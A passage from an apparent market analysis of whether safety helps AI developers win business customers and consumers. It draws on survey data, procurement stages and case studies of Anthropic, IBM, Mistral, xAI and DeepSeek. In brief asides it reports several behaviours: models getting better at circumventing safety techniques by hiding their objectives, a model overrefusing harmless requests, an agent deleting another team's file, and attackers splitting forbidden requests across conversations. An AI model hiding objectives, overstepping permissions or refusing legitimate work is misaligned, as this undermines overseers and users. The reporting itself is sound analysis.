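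Demand for safety may not have fallen between the two surveys, because Menlo asked different people and changed the wording of the safety option. According to Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024), the first survey covered 600 IT decision-makers at companies with at least 50 employees. For the second, Menlo Ventures (2025) questioned 150 technical leaders who were building AI applications at start-ups and very large companies. People who build products probably care more about what a model can do than IT departments do, since IT departments get blamed for data leaks.

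The 2024 result is also weaker than it looks. Respondents could give more than one reason, and two of the four reasons, performance and expanded capabilities, were about capability. If even 5% of respondents chose expanded capabilities but not performance, more people named some form of capability than named safety. With 600 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the order of the four reasons is uncertain. In the same passage, Menlo wrote that some companies moved to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "when the new model became state-of-the-art".

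Few customers change supplier at all. In the mid-2025 survey, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, 23% had kept the same model, and 11% (only about 16 people) had changed supplier.

In surveys of technology buyers, "security" mostly means protecting the buyer's data. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) found that companies ranked security first among the qualities they want in a technology supplier, ahead of the supplier's use of AI. EY links this to data protection and regulation. In a survey by the analyst firm Futurum, data handling and privacy came second among the criteria for choosing an AI supplier, at 51%, behind expertise at 52% and ahead of price at 45%. A hospital could give a supplier the top rating for security because the supplier encrypts patients' records, even if its model often misreads prescriptions.

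### What buyers pay for

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed senior executives at 100 large companies for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. It found that 81% were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that most of its large customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. This helps a trailing developer that wants only a company's riskiest tasks.

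Less encouragingly, the survey also found that 65% of companies preferred an established supplier when one had a suitable product, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. This finding mainly concerns applications, where Microsoft is strong. Such trust comes from a long business relationship, so it would help Amazon, which already runs many companies' computing, more than a new developer with excellent safety test results.

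The executives were not a random sample, and both venture firms have a stake in the results. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, has less of a stake in them and records what businesses pay. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reports that 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. The two companies' strongest model lines accounted for 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% a month earlier.

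SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, grew fastest. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month. SpaceXAI scored poorly in the Future of Life Institute's index, and Grok 4.7 did badly in Gray Swan's cheating tests, though buyers in October could not yet have seen those results. A poor safety record evidently did not deter thousands of businesses.

According to Menlo Ventures, "money follows capability" for now. Its *2026* (2026) estimates that the leading laboratories took 69% of what companies spent on using AI, up from 50% the year before. Their share of spending overstates their share of usage, because they charge more. By Menlo's figures, open-weight models account for 19% of usage but 4% of spending, so they cost less than a fifth as much per unit of usage as other models.

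How much customers value a supplier's safety evidence also depends on the type of work. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Menlo attributes the popularity of coding tools partly to users' ability to verify the results. Programmers can test code before using it, so they need the AI developer's safety evidence less than pharmacists do. Much of today's AI spending therefore goes to work where assurance from the supplier is worth relatively little.

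Customer service's share of the spending grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer service to favour fast, cheap models. That would help trailing developers, though mainly those that compete on price.

### How does a hospital buy an AI system?

A large customer normally puts a supplier through several checks before signing a contract. The checks vary in order and detail, but in most of them a supplier gets no extra credit for exceeding the requirements.

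| Stage | What the hospital wants to know | How safety counts |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | How does the supplier prevent and report breaches? | Pass or fail |
| Data terms | Where will it store records, for how long, and who can read them? | Pass or fail |
| Certification | Has an outside auditor checked its controls? | Usually pass or fail |
| Indemnity | Which claims against the hospital will it pay? | Negotiable |
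| Pilot | How well does the model do the hospital's work? | Scored |

Customers may rule out a supplier over its data terms before they compare models. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that these terms can matter more than benchmark scores. An American hospital needs a contract that meets HIPAA, the health privacy law, and Anthropic makes its newest models available under such contracts only in certain configurations. A trailing developer that accepts stricter terms can win a customer that the leader has to turn away. Once both suppliers meet the terms, however, the hospital compares their products.

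Certificates work in much the same way. A common one is SOC 2 Type II, for which auditors check a company's controls over a period of months. According to Stealth Cloud, a privacy company's blog, OpenAI's business product already has it. A trailing developer without the certificate may fail a customer's vetting, but getting one only brings it level with the leaders.

Buyers' guides give a rough idea of how companies compare suppliers. Claude Implementation, a consultancy, advises companies to set their essential security requirements first, then test every supplier on the same 20 to 30 tasks from the company's own work. Redress Compliance, which advises on software contracts, lists seven things to compare, including cost, data governance and the supplier's durability. None of the seven covers how often the model makes harmful mistakes or how capable it is. These guides are examples from firms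 that sell advice, and they don't show how most companies buy.

The hospital would learn very little about rare failures from a pilot of that size. In the break-even example, the leader's model completes 90% of tasks with 4 serious failures per 1,000, and the trailing developer's safer model completes 80% with 1 per 1,000. In a pilot of 30 ordinary tasks, the leader's model would complete more tasks about four times out of five. There is an 86% chance that neither model would have a serious failure, so the hospital would probably see no evidence that the trailing developer's model is safer.

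The trailing developer should therefore ask the hospital to pilot the models on 30 prescriptions chosen for their known dangers, such as drugs that react badly together. Failures might then be a hundred times as common. In that case, the leader's model would fail on about 12 and the safer model on about 3, a difference the hospital would easily notice. The hospital would still need ordinary tasks to judge how much useful work each model does.

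How the hospital scores the results matters as much as the test. Suppose its committee gives the leader 9 out of 10 for capability and 6 for safety, and gives the trailing developer 8 for capability and 9 for safety. At equal prices, the trailing developer wins if safety gets more than a third as much weight as capability. If the committee only requires each model to be safe enough, and both are, the leader wins on capability.

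An indemnity could persuade a customer more than a test result could. Atonement Licensing, another adviser, recommends comparing indemnities for intellectual property claims, such as claims that a model copied someone's work. But a developer could also promise to pay the hospital $10,000 for every serious failure. That promise would cost the safer developer an average of $10 per task and the leader $40, and the hospital would not have to know either developer's failure rate.

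The hospital would have to detect each failure and show that the model caused it, which could lead to long disputes. It would also need to trust that the developer could pay. At 500,000 tasks a year, the hospital would expect to claim $5 million from the safer supplier, and a small company might not have that much. A capability leader would get a worse deal from making such a promise, but customers would find it easier to believe.

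Sometimes the hospital's software supplier chooses the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warns that any software supplier can switch its product overnight to a powerful new model that its customers haven't assessed. Forrester recommends contracts with explicit AI and safety obligations, and wants suppliers to disclose which models they use. If buyers follow this advice, a trailing developer could use its safety evidence to sell its model to software companies that have to answer questions about AI safety from hundreds of hospitals.

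### Why did customers object to a safety measure?

A measure that protects outsiders can make a product harder to sell, as a 2026 dispute over customers' data showed. Many businesses had *zero data retention* agreements, under which an AI developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule overrode existing agreements, and customers using those models could not opt out.

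Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the company had to keep conversations and analyse them together to detect attacks that look harmless one request at a time. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, or spread a break-in over many conversations. Anthropic promised not to train on the conversations, and only a small group of approved staff could read those that its systems flagged.

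Much of the benefit of monitoring goes to the people whom attackers would otherwise harm, though it also helps customers whose passwords have been stolen. Customers bear the burden. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own clients and change contracts, and strict rules may govern who can see legal advice or confidential deals. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser who described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies.

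Although some objected to the retention rule, a copy of Anthropic's June notice, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, carries endorsements from the security chiefs of Stripe and the data company Databricks. But Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

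OpenAI did not follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) promised to keep zero data retention and previewed a system for detecting misuse without letting OpenAI staff read customers' conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the Wall Street Journal saw this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Databricks was reportedly among the first to test the system.

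Anthropic announced its own solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, helped design it.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's August preview | Anthropic's September system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer, in its own cloud account |
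| Whose staff can read flagged conversations | Anthropic's | The customer's | The customer's |
| Who receives the alerts | Anthropic | The customer, with a limited signal to OpenAI | The customer |

According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic's system reached public beta in November. Anthropic does not charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and their own staff must investigate alerts. The burden on customers is now smaller than in June, and the protection of outsiders depends more on how well each customer's security team responds.

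Within three months of the June rule, both leaders had designed ways to look for misuse across conversations while leaving the data under customers' control. This is some evidence that rivals can push each other towards better safeguards. But the customers were pressing for confidentiality, and the monitoring survived because both developers wanted it. Commercial pressure also weakened the protection for a while. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable, although it had called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks.

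The dispute did little visible damage to Anthropic. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid it rose 1.1 percentage points in October. Many of those businesses probably never had a zero-retention agreement, so any losses among banks and hospitals might not show up in the figure. Still, those customers badly wanted what Anthropic offered, and many helped redesign the safeguard instead of leaving. A trailing developer that imposed the same rule would have had much less room to negotiate.

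Forlini reports that some companies responded by considering running open-weight models on their own computers. This is an opportunity for trailing developers, who can offer customers complete control over their data without beating the leaders on capability. But a developer can't watch for misuse of a model that runs entirely on a customer's machines, so what these buyers call safety may leave outsiders less protected.

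### Do consumers choose the assistant they trust?

Consumers have no purchasing department, so trust might influence their choices more directly. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). Zou works for Profound, a company that tracks how AI assistants present brands.

When people ranked AI assistants by trust, 59% of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT placed Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

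This is partly because fewer people know Claude. But of the 34% of respondents who had used it in the past month, only about a fifth made it their main assistant, compared with about two thirds for ChatGPT. Claude did best in coding, where it was the first choice for 33% of users. That suggests people chose it more because it does a particular task well than because they found it more trustworthy in general.

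The trust rankings also have a selection problem. Of the people who knew Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may have increased users' trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it, and Zou's survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If use does build trust, a trailing developer could gain from offering free trials, but it would have to pay for them before earning anything from them.

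Zou also estimated what privacy is worth to users. Each person made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and in how they treated conversations, or could take neither. Zou valued each privacy feature at the price cut that would raise the likelihood of choosing a plan by the same amount.

| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
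| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| The developer does not train on the conversations | $2.97 |

Like the banks, consumers objected most to other people reading what they had written. They valued preventing this at $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

These values come from hypothetical choices, and the estimates leave out the times when people refused both plans. In practice, only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, though more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations, and those who did know took more steps to protect themselves. A developer with a better privacy policy would therefore have to spend money telling people about it.

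Privacy is also only one part of safety. Zou did not ask what people would pay for an assistant that gives fewer dangerous answers about medicines or money, which is closer to what a safer developer would sell.

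## What happened to AI developers that sold themselves on safety?

Supporters of the safety strategy usually point to Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with the stated aim of making AI safer. For about three years, its models were weaker than OpenAI's. By November 2026 it had the top model on the Intelligence Index and had raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is less clear how much safety contributed to that rise.

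### Anthropic's years behind the leader

Anthropic probably lost its best chance with consumers because it was cautious. It had a working version of its Claude model by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for more safety testing and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, four months before Claude went on sale. ChatGPT was still far ahead among consumers in Zou's June 2026 survey.

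Anthropic did better with businesses, and it advertised safety to them. In a brochure from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it promised protection from private harms: "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". As proof, it cited its own research on how models learn to deceive people or cheat on their goals, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and an outside leaderboard on which Claude resisted jailbreaks better than other leading models, which was the only evidence that compared Anthropic with its rivals.

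The brochure also quotes customers. An executive at nCino, a banking software company, said that one of the company's first questions to suppliers was about trust and security, and that Anthropic seemed ahead of the competition. He added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance had "blown our minds". A product manager at GitLab, a programming platform, praised Claude for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behaviour and for writing accurate code. Even these customers, whom Anthropic chose for an advertisement, did not describe accepting a weaker model for the sake of safety.

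The best evidence of what safety earned Anthropic while it trailed comes from 2023. *2025*, a Menlo Ventures report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), estimates that Anthropic received 12% of what companies spent on language models that year, against 50% for OpenAI and 7% for Google. It also estimates that businesses spent $1.7 billion on all generative AI in 2023, so Anthropic's share was worth at most about $200 million. That was a respectable start for a trailing developer, but far too little to pay for a leading model.

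Claude 2, released in July 2023, had attractions besides safety, since it could read much longer documents than OpenAI's models. It also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic admitted this when it launched Claude 3 the following March and presented fewer refusals as an improvement.

### When did companies switch to Claude?

Menlo's estimates show Anthropic's market share rising mostly after it released better models, as expected if those models drove its growth. If a reputation for safety had driven the growth, the share might have risen steadily as more companies heard of Anthropic, or jumped after its main safety announcements.

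| Date of estimate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's main releases since the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 12% | 50% | Claude, Claude 2 |
| Autumn 2024 | 24% | 34% | Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code, Claude 4 |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 |

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its market share was at its lowest. Menlo dates the rise in that share to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, as heise reported, and credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with speeding it up in February 2025. In *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), Menlo described companies' spending as shifting to a few high-performing models with private weights.

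The timing doesn't rule out that safety helped Anthropic grow. Anthropic obtained its ISO certificate in January 2025 and introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 that May, both during a period of fast growth. A steady reputation for safety could also have made each new model sell better than it would have from a less trusted company, and the timing of sales wouldn't show that effect.

Much of the growth came from programming. Tully and colleagues estimate that companies' spending on AI coding tools rose from $550 million in 2024 to $4 billion in 2025. Anthropic had 54% of the coding market by the end of 2025, up from 42% six months earlier, while OpenAI had 21%. By then, Claude models had led the coding leaderboards for 18 months. They kept their lead into 2026. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on a hard programming test, compared with 58.6%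 for GPT-5.5.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the money spent on language models in 2025 went on coding. Coding would then account for 27 percentage points of Anthropic's 40% share of total spending. Anthropic would have had 26% of the remaining spending, compared with OpenAI's 33%. Coding would explain Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI if it made up more than about 39% of spending. But Anthropic's 26% share outside coding would still be larger than the 12% it had overall in 2023, so its gains wouldn't have been confined to coding.

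Estimates differ on whether Anthropic was ahead by then. Wang and colleagues, writing for a16z, found that 44% of large companies used Anthropic's models in production but that OpenAI still took about 56% of spending. YipitData's figures for about 1,000 companies had OpenAI at around 85% and Anthropic near 55%. Menlo's estimates leave out products for end users and include successful AI start-ups, which may favour Anthropic. In each venture firm's figures, the developer it has invested in also comes first. But both firms' figures show Anthropic gaining quickly, and Wang and colleagues found a striking rise even without counting the coding start-ups.

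### What happened when its models fell back?

The summer of 2026 offers another test, because Anthropic's models lost appeal even though the company rated well on safety. It ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence up to June. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many customers disliked the company's new Opus models. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by August, OpenAI had won back ground among American companies in Ramp's payment data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed customers in September.

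Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's own standards. He blames mainly its weaker models, but also the June data-retention rule for Fable. If he is right, a safety measure contributed to the slowdown, and Anthropic's good safety ranking didn't prevent it. This is only modest evidence that customers follow the better model, because other things happened in those months, including a government order that forced Anthropic to switch off Fable temporarily in June.

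By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, and the share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic was rising. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion a year on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This figure scales up about a month of sales to a full year and isn't a forecast. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

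### Other explanations for Anthropic's success

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Many of them could buy Claude through a cloud provider they already used. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hospital that already stores its records with Amazon, for example, can add Claude without vetting an unfamiliar supplier, regardless of how safe the model is.

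Reliability, which partly combines safety with capability, is another explanation. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook, compares the cost of completing a task with different models. If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and wastes $17 of a worker's time when it fails, a completed task costs (c + 17(1 − p))/p on average.

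In his example, Claude Opus 4.8 costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so a completed task costs $2.56 once cleanup after failures is included. Meta's Muse Spark costs only about 13 cents per attempt but succeeds 75% of the time, so a completed task costs $5.83. Muse Spark would need to succeed about 87.6% of the time to match Opus's cost per completed task. A company might therefore pay Anthropic's prices to avoid cleaning up after failures, without any interest in its safety research.

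Rolfes assumed these success rates, so his figures illustrate the argument but don't prove it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comes within six cents of Opus if it succeeds 88% of the time, and would beat Opus if it were equally reliable. The argument is also discouraging for a trailing developer, because when a failure only means an unfinished task, the more capable model usually fails less, and customers can better protect themselves from that private harm by buying from the leader.

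The improvement in its coding models best fits the timing of Anthropic's gains. Safety may well have helped the company win approval from compliance departments at banks and hospitals, but its market share grew quickly only once it could also offer a leading model.

### What became of Anthropic's promises?

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not have adequate safeguards ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it believed that it led the AI race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors pressed ahead.

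Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for its safety work. Outsiders can check more easily whether a company has published a report than whether it would have paused in some future emergency. The new policy made Anthropic's safety more demonstrable in that narrow sense, but weakened the commitment. A trailing developer that adopted the same terms would never have to pause, since it would never consider itself the leader.

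Anthropic's sales did not visibly suffer after it withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic put its revenue run-rate at $14 billion in February, before the change, and Rolfes put it at $47 billion in July. The promise mainly protected outsiders from a catastrophe, so a bank that had bought Claude to write software lost little when Anthropic withdrew the promise. Any separate effect on sales is hard to detect because the change came in the same month as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

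Anthropic kept some unusual arrangements when it sold shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before a public share sale, describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. He also argues that Anthropic played down to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety, though a month later it delayed training its next model.

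According to Fried, between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its policies or terms. Outside experts suspect that much of it came from developers who were training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic may have found these customers only afterwards, so the revenue does not prove that it tolerated them, but it does show that strict enforcement would be expensive.

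Proving safety may also become harder for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". The speed of any decline matters to customers who buy from Anthropic for its safety evidence.

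### Do warnings about danger sell the most capable models?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for public release because of its hacking skills. Two months later it sold the public a version with safeguards, Claude Fable. Critics saw the warnings as advertising. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) sympathises with the critics but accepts that the cautious release may have been justified. He argues that Anthropic's sincere belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively.

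Fear of AI has also created customers for it. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026, as politicians and researchers argued about rogue AI, start-up founders saw the danger mostly as a cybersecurity problem. They wanted the best models so they could find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did. One start-up, Modal, had already replaced some of its outside security consultants with such models.

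Demand for protection against AI attacks favours capability leaders. A company that fears an attack by a powerful model wants an equally powerful one for its defence, and a weaker model with a better safety record is a poor substitute. A trailing developer that warns customers about dangerous AI may therefore send them to Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Did IBM's openness win customers?

IBM is probably the clearest case of a trailing developer with better evidence of safety than the leaders. It sells a family of small open-weight models called Granite, mainly to large companies. IBM came first in the 2025 transparency index and obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for Granite. It also publishes unusually full information about the training data, and promises to defend customers against copyright claims if they use the models on its platform.

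Granite has still remained a minor product. At the end of 2025, Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models. They named Meta, Cohere and Mistral among the suppliers of the other 12%, but left IBM in the "long tail of smaller providers". Their figures may leave out some companies that run Granite on their own computers, but hardly enough to make it a rival to Claude.

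IBM has earned much more from AI than Granite's small share suggests. From 2023 to the spring of 2025, it booked more than $6 billion of generative AI business, but about four fifths of that was consulting. Its customers were paying largely for help using AI, regardless of who had developed the model.

In October 2025 IBM announced that it would build Claude into its own software, starting with a tool for programmers. It evidently decided that its transparent Granite models were not enough for that job. Granite can still be a sensible choice for simple tasks, such as sorting documents or answering routine questions, and a supplier with both can offer customers Claude for difficult ones.

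### Did Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Mistral sell safety?

Cohere in Canada, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France won customers who had reasons to avoid the American leaders. They advertised security or trust, but they mostly offered control over data and independence from foreign suppliers.

| Developer | What it sold | Typical customers | How a customer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Models that run inside the customer's own systems | Banks, governments, technology companies | The customer controls the computers |
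| Aleph Alpha | German models that trace answers to their sources | German public authorities and manufacturers | Servers in Germany, and links from answers to documents |
| Mistral | European models, many with open weights | European companies and the French state | The customer can download many of the models |

Cohere calls itself a security-first company. Its security protects customers' data but doesn't make the model's advice any safer. Its customers include the Royal Bank of Canada, and it raised $500 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion. It ended that year with recurring revenue of about $240 million, less than a thirtieth of Anthropic's run-rate at the time.

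Aleph Alpha came closer to selling demonstrable safety. Its software could highlight the passages that had most influenced an answer, so an official could check whether the model had relied on the right regulation. The company announced more than $500 million in funding in November 2023. Less than a year later, its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps organisations use AI models, including other developers' models.

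Customers could check Aleph Alpha's answers but still preferred a stronger underlying model. The checking tool could be paired with a stronger model, so it did little to protect Aleph Alpha against the leaders.

Mistral has been the most successful of the three at raising money. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in September 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. A year later, Dotan and colleagues reported that Mistral was still bringing in billions but had been unable to overcome an "identity crisis".

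Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so safety can hardly explain its appeal. The ranking may partly reflect how little Mistral publishes, but customers who wanted evidence of safety would still have gone elsewhere. European governments and companies had another reason to choose Mistral, since buying from a French supplier reduces the risk that a decision in Washington will cut off their access to AI.

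As selling points, data control and nationality are easier for customers to verify than safety and harder for competitors to copy. A hospital can check its contract to see where its records will be stored, but it might need to review thousands of prescriptions to measure a model's error rate. A leading American developer can copy a French rival's safeguards in its next release, but not its nationality. These advantages have kept some trailing developers in business without giving their customers safer models.

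### What is Microsoft offering?

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to the magazine THE Journal, a model under the draft must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

This is an unusually open statement of a safety tax. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, for example, an agent that followed the code would have to report failure rather than delete another team's file. Some customers would find this annoying, but a hospital that has lost patients' records to an overeager agent might pay for that restraint.

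Customers have not yet had the chance to show which of these reactions is more common. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not used it to train any model, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. It will then need tests to show that its models follow the code, since any developer can write down good intentions. Microsoft also has less at stake than a trailing developer that depends on its own models, because it sells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to its cloud customers.

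### Who gained users with a weak safety record?

Even with xAI and DeepSeek included, these cases cover only eight companies, which differ in money, nationality, products and much else, so they cannot establish that safety caused any company's success or failure. Only Anthropic rose from trailing developer to capability leader after making safety its main message. But xAI and DeepSeek do show that trailing developers can win many users without a strong safety record.

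In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that was free to download and close to the leaders in reasoning. Within about a week DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. That September the US government's CAISI reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek offered users a capable model at little or no cost, and most of them bore little of the harm that such requests could cause.

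Companies were more hesitant to use DeepSeek, which had 1% of their language model use by mid-2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*. Safety may have been one reason, but many companies and governments worried more about sending data to China. Tully and colleagues found similar caution towards all Chinese open-weight models, which together had about 1% of companies' use at the end of 2025. Airbnb was one exception, and relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer-facing features.

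xAI had more public scandals than any other large developer. In July 2025 its Grok model posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In January 2026 users had it produce sexualised pictures of real women and children in such numbers that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it. That same month xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors.

Grok has since gained business customers, and its developer grew fastest in Ramp's data for October 2026. Rolfes called Grok 4.5 the best value "on paper", with a low price and live information from the social network X. These features may have attracted the new customers.

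But these users have not made Grok profitable. Rolfes put xAI's recurring revenue at about $3.2 billion in July 2026, after an operating loss of more than $6 billion in the 2025 financial year. He blamed xAI's lack of an established business product through which to sell the model, and did not mention safety. Its parent company, SpaceX, sells computing power to Anthropic, which Fried reports could soon be paying $3.1 billion a month for it, almost as much as xAI's yearly revenue.

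## Do regulators, insurers and partners favour the safer developer?

xAI and DeepSeek won their users without much evidence of safety. A trailing developer that has such evidence might get more for it from regulators, government buyers, insurers and the large companies that build AI models into their own products. These organisations can usually afford experts who know how to read a test report, and a single decision by one of them can open or close a whole market.

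### Whom do the safety laws bind?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies of any size that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. American states have mostly targeted large developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which state laws identify by the amount of computing used to train them.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model, summarise its training data, respect copyright |
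| EU AI Act, further duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
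| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Many trailing developers fall below the American thresholds, but Meta and Amazon, which earn far more than $500 million a year, do not. Cohere ended 2025 well below that amount. IBM is a huge company, but its Granite models are small. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens, about the scale of IBM's Granite 3.0, therefore needs about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of California's threshold.

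An exemption saves a small developer money. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $3 million a year, that would be 3% of revenue for a developer earning $100 million but 0.015% for one earning $20 billion. The exempt developer also misses the official scrutiny, however. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to examine the largest developers every year, while a small developer will be audited only if it chooses to hire an auditor. If hospitals and banks come to expect an audit, as they already expect a SOC 2 report, the small developer will have to pay for one just to keep up with the leaders.

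None of these laws rewards a developer for being safer than it has to be, and none requires a permit like the ones robotaxi companies need.

Europe's code of practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary document that explains how to meet the AI Act's duties. The European Commission promised developers that sign it less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that comply in their own way. This matters most to small companies, because the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine could reach 15% of turnover for a developer with €100 million, but no more than 3% for a leader with €50 billion.

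Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and IBM signed the code, but so did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signature therefore distinguishes Mistral from Meta but not from the leaders. It is also weak evidence of safety, because Mistral later came last in the Future of Life Institute's index.

### Would legal protection for certified developers help?

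Some proposals would give developers a stronger reason to prove their safety. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

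Whether such a *safe harbour* helps a safer developer depends on how strict the certifier is. In the break-even example, the leader's model has 4 serious failures per 1,000 tasks and the trailing developer's has 1. Suppose courts would make each developer pay $10,000 per failure.

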